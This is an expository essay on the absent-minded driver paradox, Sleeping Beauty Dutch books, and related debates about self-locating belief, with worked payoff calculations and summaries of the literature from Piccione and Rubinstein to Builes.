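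Tegmark's change of mind suggests a less demanding solution. The preprint still lists him as a believer because of his original article, but in *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014) he no longer expected the experimenter to be immortal. After ten rounds, her weight in the quantum state is about a thousandth of what it was when she began. He reasoned that a person is less likely to find herself in a world of lower weight, so the experimenter should expect ordinary odds of survival. This is close to the self-indication assumption, with branch weight in place of the number of observers. It requires no fact about which of two persons the survivor used to be, because it only compares the weights of the situations in which an observer might find herself. But she must treat those weights as probabilities of being in one situation or another, even when no copy is alive on the other branch to share her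 uncertainty.

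## The absent-minded driver, 1997

Game theorists came to the problem of copies by studying forgetful decision-makers. A player has imperfect recall if she makes a choice after forgetting something she knew earlier in the game. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern allowed for such players by treating two bridge partners as one player who forgets half of the cards. Later theorists mostly regarded perfect recall as part of being rational, and for decades most of game theory left forgetful players out.

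Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, returned to the subject with an extreme case they called absentmindedness. An ordinary forgetful player may forget a fact or an earlier choice, but an absentminded player cannot tell whether he has already faced the decision he is facing now. His earlier and later selves are successive instances, like Beauty on Monday and Tuesday. However, his own choice can determine whether he has a later instance at all, whereas a coin determines whether Beauty wakes on Tuesday.

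### The plan made at the bar

The absent-minded driver is a man sitting in a bar late at night, planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (worth 0 to him), and the second leads home (worth 4). If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel (worth 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

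Suppose first that he cannot use a coin or any other random device. If he plans to exit, he will leave at the first exit and get 0. If he plans to continue, he will reach the motel and get 1. He cannot plan to reach home, so his best plan is to continue.

Later, he comes to an exit. His plan takes him past both exits, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. Leaving now would give him 0 or 4, an average of 2, which is better than the motel, so he wants to leave. But if he would reason this way at every exit, he would have left at the first one. He must therefore be at the first exit now, where leaving gives the worst outcome, so he should continue, as he originally planned.

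People often abandon plans because their tastes change or they learn something. The driver's tastes haven't changed, and he already knew at the bar that he would come to an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict between two principles. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan has no reason to reconsider it unless his information or preferences change. The second is that he should always choose the act with the highest expected payoff given his present beliefs.

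A random device improves the plan but does not remove the conflict. Let p be the probability that the driver continues each time he comes to an exit. He reaches home with probability p(1 − p) and the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a coin at each exit gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The best value of p is 2/3, which gives 4/3. Randomising helps him because a new draw at each exit lets him act differently at two places he cannot tell apart. Tossing one coin at the bar would not help, because he would then do the same thing at both exits. Following earlier work by John Isbell, Piccione and Rubinstein prove that without absentmindedness there is always a plan with no randomising that does at least as well as any randomised one.

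### Reconsidering at the exit

If the driver made the trip many times, every trip would reach the first exit and a fraction p would reach the second, so 1/(1 + p) of his arrivals at an exit would be at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein take this fraction, which is 3/5 under the best plan, as his probability of being at the first exit. They count arrivals the same way thirders count awakenings.

Now let him choose a new probability q of continuing, and assume that he will use q here and at any later exit. If he is at the first exit, q is worth 4q − 3q². If he is at the second, it is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − 3q. His expected payoff is therefore

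(3/5)(4q − 3q²) + (2/5)(4 − 3q).

Keeping to q = 2/3 gives him an expected payoff of 1.6, but q = 1/3 gives him the maximum, 1.8, so he now wants to exit twice as often as he planned.

The new choice gives him reason to revise again. If he continues only a third of the time, his probability of being at the first exit rises from 3/5 to 3/4, and his best q becomes 1/2. To stop revising, he needs a p that is still the best choice given the belief it produces. For a belief b in being at the first exit, the best q is (7b − 3)/(6b). Substituting b = 1/(1 + p) and setting q equal to p gives p = (4 − 3p)/6, so p = 4/9, and he exits with probability 5/9. When he evaluates this policy at the bar, its expected value is 32/27, or about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the plan he abandoned.

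In this calculation his present choice also applies at any later exit, but it does not affect his estimate of where he is. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, let the estimate depend on the choice too. His expected payoff at an exit is then (8q − 6q²)/(1 + q), which is highest when q is about 0.53. They also say that he learns something when he sees an exit. If he imagines himself at a random time during the trip, seeing an exit rules out that he has already left the highway and is on the bad road. They defend their answer by arguing that only a driver who adopts it is safe from a Dutch book.

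A commenter on the blog post *the absent minded driver* objected that this formula counts some journeys twice. The arithmetic supports the objection, because every journey that pays anything reaches both exits, which makes the numerator twice 4q − 3q², the value of the plan. The denominator is the average number of exits the driver reaches per journey. Maximising the ratio therefore gives him the best average payoff per exit, but he makes each journey only once and wants the best payoff for that journey.

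Standard decision theory gives another reason for suspicion. In Leonard Savage's framework, an agent assigns probabilities to states of the world that do not depend on what he does. "Being at the second exit" is not such a state, because the driver gets there only if he continues at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein mention that one could therefore refuse to apply expected-utility reasoning at the exits.

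### A separate self at each exit

Economists often model people whose plans change over time as a series of selves. Each self chooses for its own moment and takes the behaviour of the others as given. Piccione and Rubinstein adapted this approach to the driver. At an exit, he assumes that if he comes to another one he will continue with probability 2/3, whatever he does now. If he is at the first exit and continues, he can then expect (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 4) = 2. His options are as follows:

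| | At the first exit (probability 3/5) | At the second exit (probability 2/5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exit now** | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| **Continue now** | 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

The two acts are equally good, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. He holds his other self's behaviour fixed, as a follower of CDT does with a copy's choices. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that any ex ante optimal policy passes this test, and later work connects this result to CDT and thirder beliefs in general.

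The result holds only if the driver has the right beliefs as well as the right rule. If he followed SSA and divided the probability of each journey equally among the exits on it, he would give the first exit a probability of 2/3. Exiting would then be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would abandon the plan and always continue. If the driver has no random device, he can only plan to always exit or always continue, and neither plan passes the test because his present self would prefer the other action.

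Passing the test doesn't show that a policy is good, either. In some problems a person must make two matching choices to do well, and one matching pair is better than the other. If each self expects the worse pair, neither can gain by changing its own choice alone, so the worse pair still passes.

### The replies

The journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published the paper with a set of replies, and the economist Bart Lipman remarked that the example had "touched a nerve". In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) denied that there was any paradox. They held that the driver can determine his action only at the exit where he is. He knows that he will reason the same way at the other exit, but he can coordinate the two actions only at the bar, before he sets out. They therefore endorsed treating his action at the other exit as fixed, which gives him no reason to change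 his plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) responded in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that these assumptions were plausible but not compelling. They asked why a driver should treat a change of mind as a one-time event that is no evidence of what he will do at the next exit, where his circumstances will be identical. A follower of EDT could ask the prisoner who takes the thousand dollars the same question.

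Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, attributed the paradox to how Piccione and Rubinstein formulated the problem. He argued that a properly formulated decision problem never treats two decisions on the same path as a single decision point. He replaced the driver with two agents who want the same outcome, are equally likely to be called first, and have no control over each other. If both use the same strategy, the only equilibrium is to continue with probability 2/3, as in the original plan. Lipman showed that Gilboa's calculation was the same as Aumann and colleagues'.

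Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that anyone would think about the drive in this way. They also noted that Gilboa's game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Since either agent is equally likely to come first, the payoff is 0 or 4, with an average of 2. The single driver cannot achieve this average because he cannot assign different roles to his two selves.

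Experiments suggest that this difference matters in practice. *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab* (Deck and Sarangi, 2006) reports that Huck and Müller tested Gilboa's two-person version in 2002. Randomly matched players behaved much as the shared random strategy predicts, but when the same two people played repeatedly, they settled into one exiting and the other staying.

Deck and Sarangi instead wanted each driver to be a single forgetful person. Students had five seconds to choose "stay" or "exit" on a road map on a handheld computer, while matching letters for money. Each map appeared twice, with other maps in between, and the two answers counted for the two exits. After a memory test, the students made a single advance choice for both exits on some maps. Deck and Sarangi report that the method made people absentminded and that a substantial number behaved as the paradox describes.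 Their results are evidence that people are tempted to change the plan, but they can't establish whether a driver should change it.

Battigalli's reply concerned forgetting more generally. In his example, a player can take 3 immediately or enter a game. If she enters, she sees a random draw of red or black and can stop with 2 or go on. If she goes on, she forgets the draw and must choose left or right. Left pays 5 after red, right pays 6 after black, and the wrong choice pays nothing. Her best plan is to enter, stop after red, go on after black and then choose right, which is worth (2 + 6)/2 = 4.

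When she sees red, she would like to go on and choose left for a payoff of 5, so her plan is inconsistent by Piccione and Rubinstein's original standard. Battigalli answered that she cannot carry out the new plan, because her later self will notice nothing unusual, assume the old plan is still in force, and choose right. He proposed that a person who reconsiders should expect to keep to the original plan at every later decision that the plan would lead to. Every optimal plan passes this weaker test, but so do some worse ones. One is to go on after red, stop after black and choose left, which is worth only 3.5.

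Piccione and Rubinstein agreed that his test suited a team whose members communicate badly, but a person who forgets the facts may still remember a conclusion. They compared such a person to an officer in the field who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still send the order to fire. Whether the player can change her later behaviour depends on which of these, facts or conclusions, she can pass on to her later self, and the standard model of a game does not specify this.

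Joseph Halpern suggested that the driver should reconsider only at the first exit he reaches. Piccione and Rubinstein could make sense of this only if the driver inferred from his wish to change the plan that he had not had the chance before. They then asked why he should learn nothing from having no such wish.

To show that the conflict survives all these replies, they imagined a computer program that works out the rational strategy for the driver at each exit. He can then type Y to follow its recommendation or N to replace it with a fixed probability of continuing at this exit and any later one. Suppose the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3 and the alternative is 1/3. If he believes that he typed Y at any earlier exit, he expects 1.6 from Y and 1.8 from N, so he prefers N. The only recommendation he would never want to replace is to continue with probability 4/9, which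 is a worse policy than 2/3 when judged from the bar.

In their original paper, Piccione and Rubinstein said that committing to the best advance plan was obviously the right rule of conduct. After the replies, they said they were still confused about the paradox and agreed with Lipman that there was no single true way to model a forgetful agent. A later article, *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, accepts that the driver's evaluation of his plan changes on the road but holds that he only appears to be in danger of abandoning it. *the absent minded driver* questions why he needs to estimate which exit he has reached, since he could simply recompute the best plan at each exit and carry it out. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should carry out the policy that looks best from its prior, so the driver should do this.

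### A value that changes on the road

The driver values the plan at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 when he reaches an exit, even if he keeps to it. In *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, Grove and Halpern (1997) observed that he would consider 4/3 fair compensation for calling off the trip before he left, but would refuse the same offer when he reached an exit. They argued that the expected value of a game to an absentminded player in the middle of it is not well defined.

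If he uses SSA, the value stays at 4/3, but he has the halfer's difficulty with an untossed coin. He assigns probability 1/3 to being at the first exit on a journey that ends there, and 1/3 to being at the first exit on a journey that continues. If he learned that he was at the first exit, he would therefore have to assign probability 1/2 to leaving there, although he is about to use a device that makes him leave with probability 1/3.

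In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) explained the change in value by taking away the driver's choice. A passenger rides in a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits he can't tell apart. At the start, his probability that the car will pass both is 1/4. At an exit it rises to 1/3, although he was certain he would reach one. Suppose someone offers him, at the start and at each exit, a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. He expects to lose $5 by buying at the start and to gain about $3.33 by buying at an exit.

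He can consistently refuse the ticket at the start and buy it at the exits. If he buys at every exit he reaches, he ends half of his journeys with one losing ticket, a quarter with two losing tickets, and a quarter with two winning ones. The average result is −15 − 15 + 35, a gain of $5 per journey. A ticket bought at the first exit is as bad a deal as one bought at the start, but one bought at the second exit more than makes up for the loss. Aumann and colleagues concluded that a probability can change without new information and without inconsistent behaviour.

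Piccione and Rubinstein used a similar bet to test the driver's beliefs. A person is equally likely to be sent down a road with one stop or a road with two, and he cannot tell the three stops apart. This problem has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. If he reasons like a halfer, he gives the one-stop road a probability of 1/2 at every stop, so he will accept a bet that pays $1.10 on the one-stop road and costs $1 on the other. If he gets this offer at every stop, he wins $1.10 on the one-stop road but loses $2 on the two-stop road, an average loss of 45 cents. Piccione and Rubinstein counted this against such beliefs, but they had no firm view about which beliefs were right.

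## Sleeping Beauty as a betting problem, 2000 to 2015

Piccione and Rubinstein had shown that a traveller who reasoned like a halfer could lose money on average. After Elga's 2000 paper, philosophers looked for bets that would lose Beauty money however the coin landed, and argued about whether such a loss would discredit her beliefs.

Elga pointed out that his case for 1/3 conflicts with the Reflection Principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen had proposed. Under this principle, someone who is certain what her credence will be tomorrow, and expects neither new information nor a lapse in her reasoning before then, should adopt that credence today. Beauty knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will fall on Monday, so Elga took her to be a counterexample.

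David Lewis defended the halfer position in a 2001 reply to Elga. According to Builes's *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, both men thought that Beauty's credence in heads should rise once she learned that it was Monday. Elga started from a credence of 1/2 after she learned this and inferred that it should be 1/3 before, while Lewis started from 1/2 before and inferred 2/3 after. Both starting points are plausible, so comparing what Beauty would lose by acting on each belief looked like a useful test.

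### A loss however the coin lands

Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, offered a Dutch book in favour of 1/3. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking he sells her a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 if it landed heads. A halfer who follows CDT considers every one of these bets fair, and the bookmaker could make her eager to accept by raising the payouts slightly. Her gains and losses are as follows:

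| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Sunday: bet on tails** | −15 | +15 |
| **Monday: bet on heads** | +10 | −10 |
| **Tuesday: bet on heads** | no bet | −10 |
| **Total** | −5 | −5 |

A thirder who follows CDT avoids the loss. At each waking she gives heads a probability of 1/3. The expected value of the bet on heads is then (1/3 × 10) − (2/3 × 10), or about −3.33, so she refuses it.

Hitchcock also described a book that seems to guarantee the thirder a loss. On Sunday she pays 15 for a bet that returns 30 on heads, and on Monday she pays 20 for a bet that returns 30 on tails. She accepts both and loses 5 either way. But the bookmaker can guarantee this loss only if he knows that it is Monday. If he offered the second bet at every waking, she would buy it twice on tails and finish 5 ahead. And if she knew that he made the offer only on Mondays, she could infer the day, lower her credence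 in tails to 1/2 and refuse. Hitchcock therefore required that the bookmaker be able to sleep, wake and forget along with Beauty. Hitchcock's book against halfers meets this requirement, since the bookmaker makes the same offer at every waking.

Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, pointed out a different weakness: a halfer who follows EDT will refuse the waking bet. She assumes that if she accepts it now, she accepts it at every waking, so she expects to win 10 on heads and lose 20 on tails, an average loss of 5 with equal credence in each.

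Draper and Pust proposed another Dutch book, in which the bookmaker tells Beauty that it is Monday before he offers the second bet. On Sunday she pays 15 for a bet that returns 30 on tails. After learning that it is Monday, a Lewisian halfer has a credence of 2/3 in heads and will pay 20 for a bet that returns 30 on heads. She loses 5 either way, because she loses 15 and gains 10 if the coin lands heads, and gains 15 and loses 20 if it lands tails. EDT does not help her, because she can learn that it is Monday only once. Double halfers avoid this loss because they keep a credence of 1/2 in heads after they learn the day.

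### What a coupon is worth

The halfer's escape through EDT shows that the price Beauty will pay for a bet depends on more than her credence. Suppose an experimenter offers her a coupon at every waking that costs x dollars and pays one dollar if the coin landed tails. She wants to maximize her total profit over all her wakings. Let t be her credence in tails.

Under CDT, she holds fixed whatever she does at any other waking. A coupon bought then adds the same amount to her total whether or not she buys one now, so she considers only the present coupon. She buys when

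t(1 − x) − (1 − t)x > 0,

which means whenever x is less than t. The halfer pays up to 1/2 and the thirder up to 2/3.

Under EDT, she treats buying now as a sign that she buys at every waking. On heads she loses x once, and on tails she gains 1 − x twice. She buys when

2t(1 − x) − (1 − t)x > 0,

which means whenever x is less than 2t/(1 + t). For the halfer this is 1 ÷ 3/2 = 2/3, and for the thirder it is 4/3 ÷ 5/3 = 4/5. The highest prices are therefore:

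| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows CDT** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **Follows EDT** | 2/3 | 4/5 |

On Sunday, Beauty can evaluate the policy of always buying with nothing but the probabilities of a fair coin. It is worth

(1/2 × −x) + (1/2 × 2(1 − x)) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive when x is less than 2/3. So 2/3 is the only price in the table that agrees with the Sunday plan. At 60 cents, the CDT halfer turns down a policy worth 10 cents on average. At 75 cents, the EDT thirder buys, and she loses 75 cents on heads and gains 50 cents on tails, an average loss of 12.5 cents. A bookmaker could make her loss certain by adding a Sunday bet at even odds on which she wins 62.5 cents on heads and loses as much on tails. She would then be 12.5 cents poorer whatever happened.

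The CDT thirder and the EDT halfer both pay that price, so Beauty's bets alone cannot show which credence she has. Armstrong later derived the same price without giving her any self-locating beliefs.

The price Beauty should pay also depends on how the experimenter settles the bets. Suppose he settles them after the experiment and counts each coupon at half its value if the coin landed tails. The CDT thirder would then pay no more than 1/2, because her expected gain, (1/3 × −x) + (2/3 × (1 − x)/2), is zero at that price. Her credence in tails would still be 2/3. In *When betting odds and credences come apart*, Bradley and Leitgeb (2006) raised this general objection to Hitchcock's assumption that Beauty's credences should match the odds she considers fair. Draper and Pust found their criticism unconvincing but had their own doubts about Hitchcock's Dutch book.

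In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz also disagreed with Bradley and Leitgeb, but he argued that a halfer who falls for a Dutch book need not be irrational. He compared Beauty's situation with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, depending on its forecast of the agent's choice.

### Multiplying once, twice or not at all

Frank Arntzenius noticed in 2002 that a follower of EDT would value Beauty's bets differently from a follower of CDT. Rachael Briggs's 2010 paper *Putting a Value on Beauty* developed the point and proved that thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are immune to Dutch books, in the original problem and in a range of variants.

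The EDT halfer and the CDT thirder accept the same bets because each multiplies by the number of wakings exactly once. Suppose a bet would gain Beauty an amount X in a world with ordinary probability P and N wakings. If she makes the bet at every waking, that world contributes P × N × X to the value of the policy. The EDT halfer keeps the probability at P and multiplies the gain by N, because she assumes that she accepts the bet N times. The CDT thirder considers one bet at a time but gives the world a probability proportional to P × N. The CDT halfer never multiplies by N, so she gives worlds with many wakings too little weight, while the EDT thirder multiplies twice and gives them too much. The absent-minded driver kept to his plan because he also multiplied only once, when he counted arrivals like a thirder and treated his other self's action as fixed.

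Briggs's proof that each belief has a decision theory to protect it in betting assumes that Beauty has exactly the same information at every waking. If the result held without this restriction, bets could never favour either belief over the other. Her information does differ between wakings in Technicolor Beauty, a variant by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum. The experimenters toss a second fair coin to decide whether she sees a red piece of paper on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday, or the reverse. The colour does not depend on the first coin.

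Now suppose that she wakes and sees red. The two coins allow four equally likely worlds, and she can exclude only the one in which the first coin landed heads and Monday's paper was blue. One of the remaining three includes heads, so her credence in heads is 1/3 under the usual formulation of the halfer's rule, in which she only eliminates worlds. She would have reached the same figure if she had seen blue, so adding an irrelevant piece of paper changes the halfer's answer to the thirder's. Briggs counted this instability against halfers.

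A halfer can avoid it by using SSA, with her wakings in the experiment as the reference class. If the coin landed heads and Monday's paper was red, she was certain to see red. In each of the two tails worlds she had an even chance, so the probability of heads is

(1 × 1/4) ÷ (1 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 1/2.

### White, black and grey rooms

Vincent Conitzer used differences in information to argue against EDT itself. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again with no memory of the earlier waking, and sees the colour of her room. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

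On Sunday, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin lands on "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if it landed on "opposite". The four worlds are equally likely, and she loses 2 in every one if she accepts all the bets:

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
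| **Sunday** | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| **Monday** | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| **Tuesday** | no bet | +9 | +9 | no bet |
| **Total** | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three of the worlds contain a white room, and each contains exactly one. Since every world has two wakings, halfers and thirders agree that she should give each of the three a probability of 1/3. Her credence in "opposite" is therefore 2/3. Under CDT, the bet has an expected return of 2/3 × 33 = 22, which is less than its price of 24, so she refuses.

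Under EDT, she also considers what her choice reveals about the black room. The two colours play exactly the same part in the experiment, so if she accepts in a white room, she can expect to accept in a black one. If the second coin landed on "opposite", she gains 9 twice. The bet is then worth

(2/3 × 18) − (1/3 × 24) = 4,

and she accepts it, as she does in a black room. She also accepts the Sunday bet, which is worth 1 on average, so she loses 2 for certain, whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

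Judged on Sunday, the policy of accepting the waking bets loses 3 on average. It looks profitable in the white room because she has ruled out the world in which Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, the only world in which accepting in a black room would lose her money. She counts her policy's profits in black rooms but leaves out its losses. In the original problem, the EDT halfer's extra multiplication makes up for omitting the thirder's weighting. Here her probabilities are already weighted correctly, so the extra multiplication is an error.

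The Dutch book works only if a choice in one state of information is evidence about choices in a different but symmetric state. A defender of EDT could deny this, perhaps with reason if Beauty knew that she used separate parts of her brain to decide in white rooms and in black ones. Conitzer answered that the Dutch book has to succeed in only some cases, such as one where a neurological examination has shown that the colour doesn't influence her decisions. Beauty also doesn't have to be certain that her choices match. The bet looks profitable as long as accepting in the white room raises her probability of accepting in the black room by more than a third.

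A halfer could also try to escape by excluding the grey wakings from her reference class. She would then give "opposite" a probability of only 1/2 in the white room, value the bet at −3 and refuse it. Conitzer considered this move but found it hard to justify without mentioning the bets, and it would be odd for a reference class to depend on what a bookmaker offers.

The problem does not require memory loss. Conitzer replaced the sleeper with two women, one who wakes in each white room and one who wakes in each black room. They bet from a joint account, and each wants it to hold as much as possible. If each assumes that the other will choose as she does, they lose in the same way as the sleeper. He was more cautious about calling this pair irrational, because it is less clear that rationality requires a group to avoid a sure loss. Still, the two women want the same thing, unlike the prisoners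 in the prisoner's dilemma. A follower of EDT could say that the theory was never meant for cases with several copies, but it would then not apply to many of the cases this subject covers. She could also adopt the policy that looked best on Sunday and refuse the waking bets, but she would then be following UDT.

### Whether good choices show correct beliefs

In 2013, James Shaw tried to test Beauty's beliefs with a game more complicated than a bet. She wakes once if the coin lands heads and four times if it lands tails, with no memory of earlier wakings. At each waking she presses Left or Right, and she receives a single payment at the end. On heads, Left earns $400 and Right $200. On tails, four Lefts earn $100 and four Rights $200. If she mixes them, she gets $200 for pressing Left on Monday or $100 for pressing Right that day. She may not randomise, and she is convinced that each person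 in this experiment presses the same button at every waking.

A thirder gives each of the five possible wakings a probability of 1/5. If she follows CDT, her expected payments depend on what she assumes about her other wakings:

| | Presses Left at other wakings | Presses Right at other wakings |
|---|---|---|
| **Left now** | $160 | $180 |
| **Right now** | $180 | $200 |

Right is better by $20 in both columns, so she presses Right every time and receives $200. If she always pressed Left, she would average $250. The EDT thirder also presses Right, because she values four Lefts at only (1/5 × 400) + (4/5 × 100) = $160. A halfer gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the extra $200 on heads is enough to make her press Left under either theory. Shaw concluded that halfers choose correctly in this game and thirders do not.

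Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, replied with a game that has no coin. Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right at each waking. She earns $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose again that she expects to do the same thing at both of her other wakings. If she presses Left at those, pressing Right now raises her payment from $200 to $300. If she presses Right at those, pressing Right now raises it from nothing to $100. Under CDT she therefore presses Right each time and receives $100, although she could have had $200. She does badly because she cannot coordinate with her other selves, not because of her credences, since everyone agrees that each day has a probability of 1/3.

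Conitzer then added a biased coin. With a probability of 99 percent the game goes on as before, and otherwise Beauty gets $100 each time she presses Left. If she follows CDT and has accurate beliefs, she still presses Right and averages $99. If she reversed the probabilities, she would press Left and average $201. She earns about twice as much with the mistaken belief, so a high payment doesn't show that a belief is correct.

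Shaw's game has the same difficulty, because what a button earns on tails depends on what Beauty presses on other days. It resembles the drive with no random device, in which the driver had no plan that his separate selves would keep. Conitzer therefore looked at additive games, in which nothing Beauty does affects how often she wakes or what she later knows, and each choice adds its own amount to the total whatever she does at other times. He proved that in such games a thirder who follows CDT always gets the highest expected total, as judged in advance. Each possible waking contributes to that total in proportion to the ordinary probability of its world. When Beauty wakes, her credence in each possible waking is proportional to that same probability, so she weighs the wakings as the Sunday planner does.

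A halfer who follows CDT can do worse. Suppose pressing Left earns 3 at a heads waking, and pressing Right earns 2 at each tails waking. She values Left at 3/2 and Right at 1, so she presses Left and earns an average total of 3/2. Always pressing Right would earn her an average total of 2.

The coupon and Hitchcock's bets are both additive games, and this seems to be the best support that betting gives to thirders. But that support depends on CDT, and Conitzer did not claim it was conclusive. He accepted that some other natural class of games might favour halfers, though he doubted it would be as compelling. A halfer may also deny that Beauty, once awake, should still want to maximise a total calculated on Sunday.

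Conitzer suggested that a myopic Beauty might separate beliefs from these complications. She is rational but cares only about the next few moments, and she receives a piece of chocolate as soon as she has chosen. Her choices at other wakings don't affect that reward, so CDT and EDT agree, and her price for a coupon is her credence in tails. But she would then have no Sunday plan that she cares about carrying out, and nothing would show that one price is better than another. He admitted that we may learn little more from such a restricted example than from the original question about her credence.

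### Dr Evil and his duplicate

When an agent has simultaneous copies, its beliefs about which copy it is can determine what it should do, even without bets. Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, imagines Dr Evil threatening the Earth from the safety of a fortress. Dr Evil learns that his opponents have created a duplicate of him with exactly the same experiences, and that they will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga asks whether Dr Evil should care.

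Dr Evil was sure who he was a moment earlier, but the duplicate remembers the same life, has just received the same news, and is equally inclined to think himself the original. Elga defends a principle of indifference: if several positions an agent might occupy within a single possible world would seem exactly the same to him, he should give them equal credence. Dr Evil should therefore be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr Evil. Elga's claim that tails-and-Monday is as likely as tails-and-Tuesday rested on the same principle.

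Let T be how bad the torture would be for him, and S how bad surrender would be if he is the original. If he refuses, he has an even chance of being tortured, so his expected loss is T/2. If he surrenders, his expected loss is S/2. He should therefore surrender if T is greater than S. Halfers and thirders can agree on this because he knows how many duplicates there are.

His decision rule starts to matter if he cares about the conquest whether he is the original or the duplicate. Under CDT, his expected loss from surrendering is still only S/2, because if he is the duplicate he cannot affect what happens in the fortress. Under EDT, the expected loss is S, because his surrender is a sure sign that the man in the fortress surrenders too. He would then surrender only if the torture were more than twice as bad as losing the Earth.

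Elga's principle applies only to positions in the same world, so it doesn't lead to a general scepticism in which everyone must worry about being a duplicate in a laboratory. It applies to Dr Evil because he knows that the duplicate exists. A person with no reason to believe in any duplicates is comparing different worlds when she wonders whether she is one. Elga treats this as an ordinary sceptical hypothesis rather than a self-locating one, and his principle doesn't require her to take it seriously.

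Builes cites a problem that Christopher Meacham raises for thirders, which involves a world where someone keeps making brains in vats whose experiences match one's own. Suppose a thirder gives this world a probability of one in a million, and a billion such brains exist in it. If she weights worlds by the number of positions she might occupy, her credence in it rises to about 99.9 percent. She should then be almost certain that she is a brain in a vat, while a halfer's credence in that world stays at one in a million.

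### Beauty as a series of people

A thirder could avoid this result by counting only her own wakings and ignoring other people who have the same experiences. Beauty would then have a credence of 1/3 in heads if she wakes twice on tails, but 1/2 if the second waking belongs to a duplicate. Whether she may draw this distinction depends on how much personal identity over time matters to rational belief.

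Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss have defended time-slice rationality, a view on which personal identity over time does not matter to rationality. As Builes describes it, the attitudes a person should have at a given time don't depend directly on her attitudes at other times, and her beliefs about what she thinks at other times should play the same role as her beliefs about what other people think. One motivation is that it would be strange if a person had to solve puzzles about personal identity, such as Parfit's divided brain, before she could know what to believe about a coin.

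On this view, Beauty's Monday and Tuesday selves are related much as Dr Evil and his duplicate are. This somewhat weakens the Dutch book arguments, because a loss spread over Sunday, Monday and Tuesday is like a loss spread over several people. Conitzer had the same reservation about his example of two women with a joint account.

Builes argues that anyone who accepts time-slice rationality should be a double halfer. His main argument concerns accuracy. If Beauty's credence in heads is h, a standard measure of its inaccuracy is (1 − h)² if the coin landed heads and h² if it landed tails. She could try to minimise the expected total over all her wakings,

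(1/2 × (1 − h)²) + (1/2 × 2h²),

which is lowest when h = 1/3. Or she could average over the wakings in each world, which removes the 2 and gives h = 1/2. The choice between adding and averaging also decided what the incubator's outsider should pay for a ticket, and accuracy alone does not settle it.

Builes thinks that time-slice rationality favours minimising the average inaccuracy of Beauty's wakings rather than the total. If she minimises the total inaccuracy of her own wakings, she must treat Tuesday differently depending on whether she or a duplicate wakes, which time-slice rationality forbids. Averaging treats both cases alike. He also holds that the average is the inaccuracy she should expect of her present self when she doesn't know which self that is. A thirder can object that this expectation depends on how likely she is to be in each situation, so the calculation returns whichever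 answer she started with. If she uses the thirder's probabilities of 1/3 for a heads waking and 2/3 for a tails waking, the expected inaccuracy of her present credence h in heads is (1/3 × (1 − h)²) + (2/3 × h²), which is lowest at h = 1/3.

The case against making identity matter is stronger. Suppose that on tails a surgeon replaces half of Beauty's body with matching parts before Tuesday, and that she thinks it equally likely that the person who wakes will be her or someone else. If her credence in heads should be 1/3 when that person is her and 1/2 when it is someone else, it should now be 5/12. She could then change it by reading about the metaphysics of personal identity, which should not be a way to learn about a coin. If the reading lowered her confidence that she would survive the surgery to 1/4, her credence in heads would rise to 11/24. (Builes gives 3/8, but he has swapped the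 weights 1/4 and 3/4.)

Time-slice rationality also helps double halfers answer the objection that Beauty's credence in heads must rise when she learns that it is Monday, because she has eliminated a tails waking. The objection relates her beliefs at two different times, and Builes argues that nobody has derived it from rules about a single time. He also repeats Bostrom's point that Beauty loses evidence as well as gaining it when she learns the day, because she no longer believes that nobody has told her the day.

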